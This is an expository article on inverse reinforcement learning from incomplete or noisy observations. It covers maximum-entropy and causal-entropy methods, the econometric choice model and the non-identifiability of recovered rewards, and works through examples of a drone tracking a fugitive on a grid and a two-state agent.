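# Inverse reinforcement learning from incomplete or noisy observations: maximum entropy, expectation-maximisation and the ambiguity of recovered rewards

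## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and where observation can fail

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's observed behaviour to infer a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, under which that behaviour makes sense. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm finds the behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give two main reasons for inferring rewards. Rewards are hard to write by hand (a car merging onto a busy motorway has to trade speed against several kinds of gap), and a reward often stays useful after a change in the environment that would make copied behaviour worthless. Engineers have used the approach to teach helicopters aerobatics from recordings of expert pilots. Economists have a parallel tradition called dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat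 and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Textbook versions of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the observer sees everything the agent does. In practice, cameras have blind spots, sensors give wrong readings, and hospital databases are incomplete.

### A fugitive crossing a grid

Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, simulate a drone watching a fugitive move through a grid of twelve sectors, four across and three up. Sector (4,3) is safe, and the sector just below it, (4,2), carries a penalty. Forest covers some of the grid, and there the drone can't see where the fugitive is or which way it moves.

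The standard model for this is a Markov decision process (MDP). Its states are the twelve sectors, and its actions are the four compass moves. Its transition probabilities are 0.9 for the direction the fugitive intended and 0.1 spread over the other three. "Markov" means that the next sector depends only on the current sector and the chosen move. The MDP also has a reward and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one run of states and actions, five steps long in this experiment.

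Bogert and colleagues build the reward from three features, each either on (1) or off (0). The first, φ₁, is on for every move, φ₂ is on when the fugitive reaches the safe sector, and φ₃ is on when it reaches the penalty sector. The reward is their weighted sum:

$$R_\theta(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \theta_2\phi_2(s,a) + \theta_3\phi_3(s,a)$$

The numbers θ are the reward weights, set here to −1, 10 and −10 for illustration. If the fugitive starts at (1,3) and makes three successful moves east to the safe sector, it receives −3 for moving and 10 for arriving, a total of 7. With γ = 0.9, the moves contribute −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71. The arrival reward comes after three steps, so it contributes 10 × 0.729 = 7.29, and the discounted total is 4.58.

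Because moves can slip, the fugitive can choose only a policy, not a trajectory. The value of a policy is the average discounted total reward it brings, and an optimal policy has the highest value from every state. A feature expectation is the average discounted total of a single feature along a policy's trajectories. With a linear reward, the value of a policy is the sum of its feature expectations, each multiplied by its weight. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have the same value for any weights θ.

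### Why the inverse problem has no single answer

The drone's observer knows the sectors, the moves, the slip probabilities, γ and the list of features, and wants θ. In the simplest version the observer looks for a reward under which the fugitive's policy is optimal. Stuart Russell pointed out in 1998 that this is ill-posed. Set all three weights to zero: every trajectory then totals zero, no policy beats any other, and whatever the fugitive did was optimal. Any constant reward has the same effect. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the difficulty degeneracy and worked out the whole set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for a reward that depends on the state alone:

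$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here R lists the reward of each state, $P_\pi$ holds the transition probabilities under the observed policy π, $P_a$ holds those for always taking action a, and I is the identity matrix. The factor $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the long-run value of each state under the policy. So the condition requires that, from every state, one step under the policy leads on average to at least as much value as taking action a. These linear inequalities usually have a whole region of solutions, which always includes R = 0.

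Amin and Singh separate the zero reward from two other sources of ambiguity. The first is that two rewards can differ only by a shift and a rescaling, as (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) do. They prove that such a change never alters which policies are optimal, in any environment. The second, more serious source is that behaviour in one environment can be optimal under two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Watching the agent in further environments can reduce this second ambiguity, but no number of experiments can rule out the zero reward.

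The result about shifts needs some care in the fugitive's case, because adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled (*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, 2026). Suppose a run ends when the fugitive reaches safety. If we add 2 to the reward of every step, a move that had a reward of −1 now has a reward of 1, which gives the fugitive a reason to delay reaching safety. Amin and Singh's agents never stop collecting reward, so the constant raises every policy's return equally.

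Ng and Russell addressed this ambiguity by preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This yields an answer, but the preference comes from the observer and is not evidence about the agent. The ambiguity remains even when the agent sometimes takes worse actions. For the usual model of such an agent, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential, an adjustment that depends on the state.

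### Likelihood and entropy

If the agent is assumed to act optimally, a single odd action can rule out a reward that explains all the others. Probabilistic methods instead rate how well each reward explains the observed actions. They do this by assuming a behavioural model, which is a rule that links the agent's reward to its policy. Commonly, the rule makes better actions more likely without excluding any.

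The likelihood of a reward is then the probability that the model, given that reward, assigns to what the observer saw. Suppose the drone sees five moves. Under the zero reward all four directions are equally good, so each observed move has probability ¼ and all five have probability (¼)⁵, or about 0.001. If the policy under another reward gives each of those moves probability 0.7, all five have probability 0.168, which is about 170 times higher. The slip probabilities multiply both figures equally, so they don't affect the comparison. Any behaviour is optimal under the zero reward, so a test of optimality can't rule it out, but its likelihood here is much lower than the other reward's. However, a reward's likelihood is not the probability that the reward is true, and several rewards can tie for the highest likelihood.

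Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and in bits it is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. If a fugitive is equally likely to go in any of four directions, the entropy of the move is 2 bits. If one direction has probability 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.63 bits, and if the direction is certain, it is zero. Maximum-entropy methods choose the highest-entropy distribution over trajectories that matches the observed feature averages, because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages.

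### From signals to behaviour, and from behaviour to reward

All of this supposes that the observer already has a trajectory. What a drone really has is signals: position fixes, camera frames, stretches with nothing in them. Somebody has to turn those into a record of states and actions first, and *IRL in General Environments*, a short online proposal, complains that the literature often leaves that step unspecified. So there are two inferences to make, one from signals to behaviour and one from behaviour to reward. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, write a likelihood that contains both. In simplified notation it is

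$$P(\text{signals}\mid\theta) = \sum_{\tau} P(\text{signals}\mid\tau)\,P(\tau\mid\theta)$$

where τ runs over every trajectory the agent might have taken. The first factor is the observation model, the probability of these signals if τ is what happened. The second is the probability that an agent with weights θ produces τ, and it combines the policy with the transition probabilities. The sum is large even for a toy. Twelve sectors and four moves make 48 pairs, and there are about 255 million sequences of five pairs, though most of them are impossible because a single move cannot cross the grid.

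θ also appears in the second factor, so the observer's view of what the fugitive wants affects the observer's view of what the fugitive did. If it fears the penalty sector, it probably went round. If it doesn't, it may well have gone straight through.

A small example shows how the two ambiguities compound. Suppose the drone sees the fugitive at (3,1), loses it under the trees for two steps, and finds it again at (4,3). Three routes fit these observations. One avoids the penalty sector by going through (3,2) and (3,3), and the other two cross it at (4,2), coming from either (3,2) or (4,1). All three take three moves and end in safety, so they differ only in φ₃. If the fugitive avoided the sector, its weight on the sector, θ₃, is probably negative, though it could be zero, since an indifferent fugitive could also take that route. If it crossed the sector, θ₃ is probably zero or positive, unless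 the fugitive slipped. The observations don't show which happened, so θ₃ could have any sign. A clear view of the detour would have helped considerably, but the size of θ₃ would still be uncertain, because weights of −1 and −10 both send the fugitive round.

### Four ways for the record to fall short

The least serious problem is having too few trajectories. Amin and Singh distinguish an observer who knows the agent's full policy from one who has only sample runs. The second observer learns nothing directly about sectors the fugitive never entered. More runs of the same kind supply the missing information, at least for the sectors the fugitive does visit.

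Occlusion, the complete loss of some states or actions from the record, can cause errors that more data does not remove. Bogert and colleagues gave each method up to 50 trajectories and measured inverse learning error (ILE), the value lost under the true reward by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. When the whole grid was visible, the ILE of a standard maximum-entropy method fell with more trajectories. When trees hid part of the grid, the same method skipped the hidden steps, and its ILE stayed well above zero however many trajectories it received. If a feature is active only under the trees, a method that skips those steps has no data from which to learn its weight. Two other methods reached zero ILE on the same kind of data, so much of the error came from how the standard method handled the missing steps. Even zero ILE shows only that the learned policy is optimal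 under the true reward, and does not determine the reward weights, because different rewards can share an optimal policy.

Occlusion can also hide part of an action. In Bogert and colleagues' second experiment, cameras recorded people sorting balls into bins but could not measure how hard they gripped the balls, which mattered because some were made of soft clay.

Under occlusion the observer knows which observations are missing, but nothing marks a false sensor reading as false. In Suresh and Doshi's version of the fugitive problem, on a four-by-four grid, a hidden tunnel connects sector (2,3) to the goal at (3,3). When the fugitive is at the goal, the drone's sensors place it at (2,3) with probability 0.3. If the sensors are otherwise accurate and the fugitive is equally likely to be in either sector, a report of (2,3) is wrong with probability 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. An observer who trusts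 these reports will sometimes conclude that the fugitive stopped one sector short of the goal when it had reached it. Noise and occlusion often occur together. In Suresh and Doshi's recordings of a person sorting onions, the vision system was wrong roughly 30% of the time, and passers-by blocked an average of four states per trajectory.

In the fourth failure, the agent acted on information that nobody recorded, and the data contain no sign of the omission. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else, but the database omits blood pressure. An observer may conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. The data fit equally well with every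 decision having been right and a column being missing. More patients from the same database would not show which explanation is correct, so the observer has to decide whether to trust the record-keeping or the doctors.

Rawat and Rust explain that economists' models assume the observer sees less than the agent. The agent's choice is fully determined by the recorded state and some private factors, but it looks random to an observer who sees only the recorded state. A policy that spreads its probability over several actions can therefore describe either an agent that chooses at random or one whose choices depend on information the observer lacks.

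### Whose uncertainty

In the drone example, the fugitive always knows which sector it is in, even when trees leave the observer unsure. If the fugitive were itself lost in fog, it would act on a belief, a set of probabilities over where it might be, and its policy would map beliefs to actions. The usual model for this is a partially observable MDP, and Arora and Doshi describe a method by Choi and Kim that infers rewards for such agents. Suresh and Doshi don't use these methods for their own problem because their agent perceives its own state perfectly and so needs no model of belief.

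Confusing the two cases can distort the inferred reward. Suppose the fugitive enters the penalty sector because it thought it was somewhere else. An observer who assumes the fugitive knew its location will count the step as evidence that it does not mind the penalty, and will move θ₃ towards zero. A better camera on the drone would only make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion, because the step did happen and the error is in what the observer assumes the fugitive knew.

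## Maximum entropy with complete observations

Suppose no trees block the drone's view and it records every state and action correctly. The observer then only has to infer the reward from the behaviour. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed in 2004 finding a policy that matches the agent's feature expectations, but many policies can do so, and they gave no rule for choosing among them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose among them using the maximum-entropy rule, which Edwin Jaynes had proposed for statistics in 1957.

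A choice among three options illustrates the maximum entropy rule. An agent repeatedly picks option 0, 1 or 2. Each pick is a one-step trajectory, and the only feature is the option's number. The observer records shares of about 0.095, 0.25 and 0.655, so the average is 0.25 + 2 × 0.655 = 1.56. Many other distributions have this average. An agent that picks only 1 and 2, with probabilities 0.44 and 0.56, also averages 1.56, and its choice has an entropy of 0.99 bits. An agent that picks only 0 and 2, with probabilities 0.22 and 0.78, has the same average and an entropy of 0.76 bits. The recorded distribution has the highest entropy possible at this average, 1.22 bits.

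### From matched averages to reward weights

For longer trajectories, assume for now that every action has a certain outcome, and leave out discounting. Let f(τ) be the total of each feature along trajectory τ, and let $\tilde f$ be the average of those totals in the record. The task is to find probabilities p(τ) that maximise entropy, sum to 1 and give the features an average of $\tilde f$. The usual technique is to form a Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier in front:

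$$L = -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau) + \theta\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau)f(\tau) - \tilde f\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau) - 1\Big)$$

Logarithms are natural from here on, which changes the units of entropy but not which distribution has the most. At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each p(τ) is zero:

$$-\log p(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\tau) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for p(τ) gives an exponential. The multiplier λ only scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1, and a normalising constant Z(θ) can do that job:

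$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}$$

This model is log-linear, meaning that the probability of each trajectory is proportional to the exponential of the weighted sum of its features. The exponent θ·f(τ) is the trajectory's total reward under reward weights θ. Trajectories with equal reward are therefore equally likely, and a trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely.

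The weights enter the derivation as Lagrange multipliers on the constraint on average feature counts. Interpreting them as the agent's reward is a further step, because the derivation does not assume that the agent has goals.

To find θ, put the solution back into the Lagrangian. What remains is the dual function, which depends on θ alone and which the observer minimises:

$$g(\theta) = \log Z(\theta) - \theta\cdot\tilde f, \qquad \nabla g(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)f(\tau) - \tilde f$$

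The gradient of the dual is the model's feature expectation minus the observed one. If the model produces too little of a feature, a gradient descent step raises that feature's weight. The dual is convex because its second derivative is the variance of the features under the model, which is never negative. Gradient descent with a suitable step size therefore can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

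In the three-option example, Z(θ) = 1 + e^θ + e^{2θ}. At the starting point θ = 0, the options are equally likely and the model's mean is 1. The gradient is 1 − 1.56 = −0.56, so a full-size step moves θ to 0.56. There the mean is about 1.36, and the next step moves θ to 0.76. The steps shrink, and θ settles at about 0.96, where the model's probabilities are 0.095, 0.25 and 0.655.

### The same weights by maximum likelihood

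An observer with no interest in entropy could start from the log-linear model and look for the θ that makes the record most probable. For N observed trajectories, the average log-likelihood is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(\tau_i) = \theta\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(\theta) = -g(\theta)$$

Maximising the likelihood is therefore the same calculation as minimising the dual. Rawat and Rust point out that this duality is a general property of log-linear families and does not depend on reinforcement learning. The calculation requires $\tilde f$, which an observer with an incomplete record does not have.

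Maximum entropy justifies the exponential form, whereas maximum likelihood assumes that form and picks the weights within it. Neither derivation checks whether the agent fits the form. The calculation uses only the average of the record, so an agent with shares of 0.20, 0.04 and 0.76, which also average 1.56, receives the same θ of 0.96. The fitted model would predict option 1 about six times as often as this agent chooses it. An observer with complete data can detect the error by comparing the predicted and observed shares, but not by comparing the averages, which match.

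### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the rest from their start and end points. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route and 77.3% for another probabilistic model. The lead over the other probabilistic model was small on this measure but clearer in the average log probability of the real routes, which was −6.85 for the 2008 method and −7.91 for the other model.

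Even this record was not strictly complete. The GPS fixes were sparse, so a separate statistical filter first reconstructed the path along the roads, and the researchers discarded about 30% of trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They then fitted the maximum-entropy model to the reconstructed paths as though these were the true ones. Accurate route prediction is evidence about the distribution of behaviour, but the researchers could not check the learned weights against what the drivers wanted, because nobody had an independent measure of their preferences.

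The rival model rated each turn separately, by the reward of the best route available after it. Suppose a driver reaches a junction where one branch leads straight to the destination and the other forks again into two routes, and all three routes are equally good. Under the rival model, the driver takes each branch half the time, so the direct route gets probability ½ and the other two get ¼ each. The maximum-entropy model rates whole routes, so it gives each one ⅓. But its probabilities depend on how the map divides up the routes. If the map instead shows the direct route as two nearly identical ones, their combined probability rises from ⅓ to ½, although the driver's situation has hardly changed.

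### Why chance outcomes break the trajectory model

Roads suit the derivation because a driver who turns left goes left. The fugitive's moves slip one time in ten. For such environments Ziebart and colleagues offered an approximation in 2008, which multiplies the exponential by the transition probabilities:

$$p(\tau) \propto e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

They assumed that randomness in the transitions has only a limited effect on behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives an example in which the effect is large. An agent can walk to a goal through a midpoint, which always works, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a trap. The reward is 1 at the goal, −100 in the trap and 0 at the midpoint.

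Without discounting, the formula gives the walk a weight of e ≈ 2.72, the successful shortcut ½e ≈ 1.36, and the trap ½e^{−100}. After normalising, their probabilities are about two-thirds, one-third and almost zero. No real agent could behave like this, since an agent that takes the shortcut a third of the time lands in the trap a sixth of the time.

The formula models the agent as if it could give up reward to get a lucky transition. A transition of probability ½ subtracts log 2, or about 0.69 units of reward, inside the exponent, and a good enough outcome outweighs this penalty. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the same fault as a bias term that makes the modelled agent maximise its reward plus the log probabilities of the transitions.

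The error carries over to the inferred reward. Suppose a sensible agent walks every time. If the goal has reward 1 and the midpoint 0, making the trap worse can't raise the model's probability of walking above two-thirds, because the trap's weight is already close to zero. To explain why the agent always walks, the observer has to change another reward, perhaps by concluding that the agent likes visiting the midpoint.

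### Causal entropy and the soft Bellman equations

The entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts, the unpredictability of the agent's actions and the unpredictability of the environment's responses. A method that maximises the sum favours actions with uncertain results, even if it holds the transitions at their true probabilities. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, keep only the part that belongs to the agent. With discounting, it is

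$$H_c(\pi) = E_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The entropy here is called causal because each action's probability depends only on what the agent knows when it acts, so it can't depend on a slip that happens later. The observer takes the transition probabilities as fixed and maximises the causal entropy $H_c$ over policies, again requiring the model's discounted feature expectations to match the observed ones.

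The Lagrangian works as before. For fixed θ, it asks for the policy that maximises expected reward plus causal entropy. Such a policy is called soft-optimal, because better actions are likelier but none is excluded. At a single decision, with values x_a for the available actions, the probabilities that maximise average value plus entropy are proportional to $e^{x_a}$, and the maximum they reach is $\log\sum_a e^{x_a}$. Applying this result backwards from the end of the trajectory gives the soft Bellman equations:

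$$Q(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$$

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the soft-optimal policy afterwards, and V(s) is the value of being in s. This equation has the logarithm of a sum where the ordinary Bellman equation, which describes a perfectly optimal agent, has the maximum of Q. The two are close, since with four actions V exceeds the best Q by at most log 4, or about 1.39.

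In the shortcut example, the walk has Q = 1 and the shortcut has Q = ½ × 1 + ½ × (−100) = −49.5. The policy takes the shortcut with a probability of about e^{−50.5}, or one in 10²². Q now averages over the outcomes that the agent can't choose between, so the weight on the trap affects behaviour as it should.

When every action has only one possible outcome, the causal and trajectory versions agree. At the taxi junction, if each route is worth r, the branch with two routes has value log(2e^r) = r + log 2. The driver therefore takes that branch with probability ⅔, and each route again has probability ⅓. When transitions are random, the simple formula for a path's probability no longer holds. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) corrects an earlier statement of the result by replacing the raw rewards in the exponent with soft Q-values.

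To fit θ, the observer repeatedly solves the soft Bellman equations backwards in time for the current weights, runs the resulting policy forwards to find its feature expectations, and moves θ by a fraction of the gap between the observed expectations and the model's. This requires knowing the transition probabilities and solving the planning problem again for each update.

The link to likelihood still holds, with two qualifications from Gleave and Toyer. When γ is below 1, the matching likelihood is discounted. It raises the probability of the action at time t to the power γ^t, so later actions have less influence. The proof also assumes that transitions in the data occur at their true rates, which is only approximately true of a finite sample. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves the corresponding duality for infinitely long trajectories.

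Ziebart and colleagues also proved in 2010 that the causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what the agent does. The worst case is taken over all agents with the same feature expectations. This is a good reason to use the policy for prediction when only these feature averages are known, but it gives no such assurance about the reward. In a simulation, they trained the method on five poor attempts at hovering a helicopter. An optimal controller for the learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost. A method that looked for a cost making the demonstrations optimal did badly because no such cost existed. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis, extends the applications to pedestrians' movements indoors.

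### The economists' version

Econometricians had reached the same choice formula decades earlier without maximising entropy. In the model that Rawat and Rust describe, the agent's private factors take the form of a random shock, ε(a), added to the reward of each action. The agent takes whichever action has the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with scale σ, the observer sees action a with probability

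$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{b}e^{Q(s,b)/\sigma}}$$

At σ = 1 this is the soft-optimal policy. If the shocks have mean zero, the Bellman equations also match, because the expected maximum of Q(s,a) + ε(a) over actions is the same logarithm of a sum.

The entropy bonus equals the average shock on the chosen action. An agent picks a generally poor option only when something makes it unusually attractive, so the shock averages −σ log π(a|s) over the occasions when the agent picks a. In the three-option example with σ = 1, this average is 2.35 for option 0 and 0.42 for option 2. Over all the agent's choices it is 0.85, which is the 1.22 bits of entropy converted to nats.

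*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* concludes that no record of states and actions can distinguish the two accounts. On the economists' account, option 0 was the best choice on the 9.5% of occasions when the agent took it, whereas Gleave and Toyer treat such choices as random mistakes, which would have left the agent worse off. A third reading is that the agent values variety for its own sake, though Rawat and Rust doubt that people do. All three readings give a θ of 0.96.

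### When the weights are unique

Only one distribution over trajectories has the highest entropy for given features and averages, but several sets of weights may describe it. This happens whenever some combination of the features is redundant, meaning that it has the same total on every possible trajectory. Suppose the observer of the three options adds a second feature, the distance from option 2. The two features always sum to 2, so only the difference between their weights affects behaviour. Weights of (0.96, 0), (0, −0.96) and (10.96, 10) all produce shares of 0.095, 0.25 and 0.655.

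In the fugitive's grid, the feature φ₁ is on for every move, so if every run lasts exactly five moves, its total is 5 whatever the fugitive does. The factor $e^{5\theta_1}$ then appears in both the numerator of each run's probability and Z(θ), and cancels. Values of −1, −100 and +3 for θ₁ fit equally well, so we can't learn from the record how much the fugitive dislikes moving. If runs instead end at the safe sector, their lengths differ and θ₁ affects their relative probabilities.

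Sometimes no finite weight matches the observed mean. If the agent picks option 2 every time, the observed mean is 2, and the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows. Observers usually handle this by requiring the model to match the averages only approximately, which Ziebart and colleagues note is equivalent to penalising large weights. The penalty makes θ finite, but the size of θ then depends partly on how much mismatch the observer allows.

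The scale of θ remains ambiguous even when the features are independent and the data are plentiful. If w is the value the agent places on each step up the options and σ is the scale of the shocks, behaviour depends only on the ratio θ = w/σ. An agent with w = 0.96 and σ = 1 therefore makes the same choices as one with w = 9.6 and σ = 10. Setting σ to 1, as the soft Bellman equations do, is a choice of units, but it becomes a substantive assumption when an observer compares two agents, because a larger θ may mean a stronger preference or smaller shocks. To distinguish the two, the observer needs information beyond the choices, such as a known value for the difference between two options.

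## What complete observations leave undecided about the reward

Many rewards can remain even after the observer has removed redundant features and settled the scale of the reward. Suppose the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ, and λ, the weight the agent puts on entropy (equivalent to the economists' σ). Suppose also that the agent visits every state often enough for the observer to determine its policy π by counting. The unknown reward may now be any function of state and action, not just a weighted sum of listed features. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit such a policy.

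### One free number for every state

Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value function:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

To see why, move the discounted next value to the left-hand side. If v is the value function, then the left-hand side is Q(s,a), so Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The soft value of the state is then

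$$\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda} = v(s) + \lambda\log\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = v(s)$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the soft Bellman equations for this reward, and the policy they give, $e^{(Q(s,a)-v(s))/\lambda}$, is π.

The proof still has to exclude a second solution V. Let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ. Substituting V into the soft Bellman equations gives

$$e^{g(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\exp\Big(\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,g(s')\Big)$$

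Let m be the smallest value of g. Every exponent on the right is at least γm, so at the state where g = m we have $e^m \ge e^{\gamma m}$. Since γ is below 1, m can't be negative. The same argument shows that the largest value of g can't be positive. So g is zero everywhere and V = v.

Every reward that produces π has this form, because rearranging the equation for the soft-optimal policy gives the formula with the agent's own value function as v. But the observer cannot determine that value function from the policy.

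Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. In the fugitive's grid, a general reward has 48 numbers and the policy supplies 36 independent ones, so 12 remain undecided.

### Two rewards behind one policy

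Consider an agent that moves between two states, A and B. In each state it can stay or switch to the other, and it stays with probability 0.8. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. If v is zero in both states, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the policy. If v is 10 in A and 0 in B, it gives quite different rewards:

| State and action | Reward with v = (0, 0) | Reward with v = (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.22 | 0.78 |
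| A, switch | −1.61 | 8.39 |
| B, stay | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| B, switch | −1.61 | −10.61 |

The first reward describes an agent that mildly dislikes switching in either state. Under the second, leaving A brings a large immediate gain and returning to A brings an even larger penalty. Both rewards produce the same policy. Under the second reward, staying in A has Q = 0.78 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.78, while switching has Q = 8.39, all of it immediate reward because the next state has value 0. The gap is 1.39, or log 4, so the agent stays four times as often as it switches. The first reward gives the same gap from immediate rewards alone.

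The two rewards differ by potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999 as a way to change a reward without changing the best policy. The change adds a state's potential w(s) and subtracts the discounted potential of the next state. Here w is the difference between the two value functions, 10 in A and 0 in B. Along any trajectory the added terms cancel in sequence:

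$$[w(s_0)-\gamma w(s_1)] + \gamma[w(s_1)-\gamma w(s_2)] + \dots = w(s_0)$$

The agent's total reward rises by 10 if it starts in A and doesn't change if it starts in B, whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to behave differently. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case in which every state has potential c/(1 − γ).

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* credits this result to the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions over a finite number of steps, where the reward can also change freely on events of probability zero.

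An observer can get a unique answer by adopting a convention. Econometric models, for instance, often set the reward of one action to zero in every state, which supplies the n missing numbers. In the example, setting the reward for staying to zero makes the reward for switching −1.39 in both states. But if the agent's true reward is the one in the right-hand column, this answer is wrong, and more observations of the same kind would not reveal the error.

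### Harmless in the same environment

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that may also depend on the state the agent reaches. This adds a second kind of ambiguity, next-state redistribution, in which the rewards for an action's possible outcomes change but their probability-weighted average stays the same. Suppose a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and slips with probability 0.1. Adding 9 to the reward for slipping and subtracting 1 from the reward for succeeding leaves the average unchanged, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. The reward for an outcome that never happens can take any value.

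Skalse and Abate prove that a soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to these two changes. Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies in the environment where the observer watched the agent, so every compatible reward ranks all policies there correctly, not just the best one. If the observer wants a robot to do the same task in the same environment, it doesn't matter which of the infinitely many compatible rewards the method returns, provided that the agent was soft-optimal.

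A perfectly optimal agent reveals less about its reward than one that sometimes chooses the worse action. If the two-state agent always stayed, the observer would learn that staying is better but not by how much, whereas the 80% figure fixes the gap at 1.39. Skalse and Abate show that, outside the smallest environments, two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

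### What happens when the environment changes

Predicting what the agent would do elsewhere is harder. Cao and colleagues connect this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model of their old decisions is a poor guide to their new ones.

Suppose the switch in A breaks, so that pressing it leaves the agent in A. Both actions there now lead to the same state, so only their immediate rewards affect the agent's choice. Under the first reward, staying earns −0.22 and switching −1.61, so the agent still stays 80% of the time. Under the second, staying earns 0.78 and switching 8.39, so it stays only about once in 2,000 times. An observer who had seen only the original environment would have no evidence favouring either prediction.

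This is consistent with the 1999 result, in which Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping preserves optimal policies under any transition probabilities, because their shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. With the broken switch, the term for switching in A would be 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 instead of 10, and the reward would fall from 8.39 to −0.61. Staying would still be better by 1.39. A reward listed only by state and action keeps the old term, so it assigns 8.39 to pressing the switch even if the agent doesn't reach B. In the original environment, pressing the switch always led to B, so the observer couldn't tell which of the two the reward was for.

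Skalse and Abate define the STARC (standardised reward comparison) distance to measure how far apart two rewards are. It removes any difference due to potential shaping or next-state redistribution, rescales each reward to length 1, and then takes half the straight-line distance between the results. The distance is 0 exactly when two non-constant rewards rank all policies the same way, and its maximum of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses little value under the other, relative to the range of values that policies can achieve.

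The distance depends on the environment, because the environment determines which differences between rewards matter. For the two rewards in the table, it is 0 with the original switch and about 0.999 with the broken one. With the broken switch, the best policy under the first reward stays in both states, while the best policy under the second goes to A and keeps pressing the switch.

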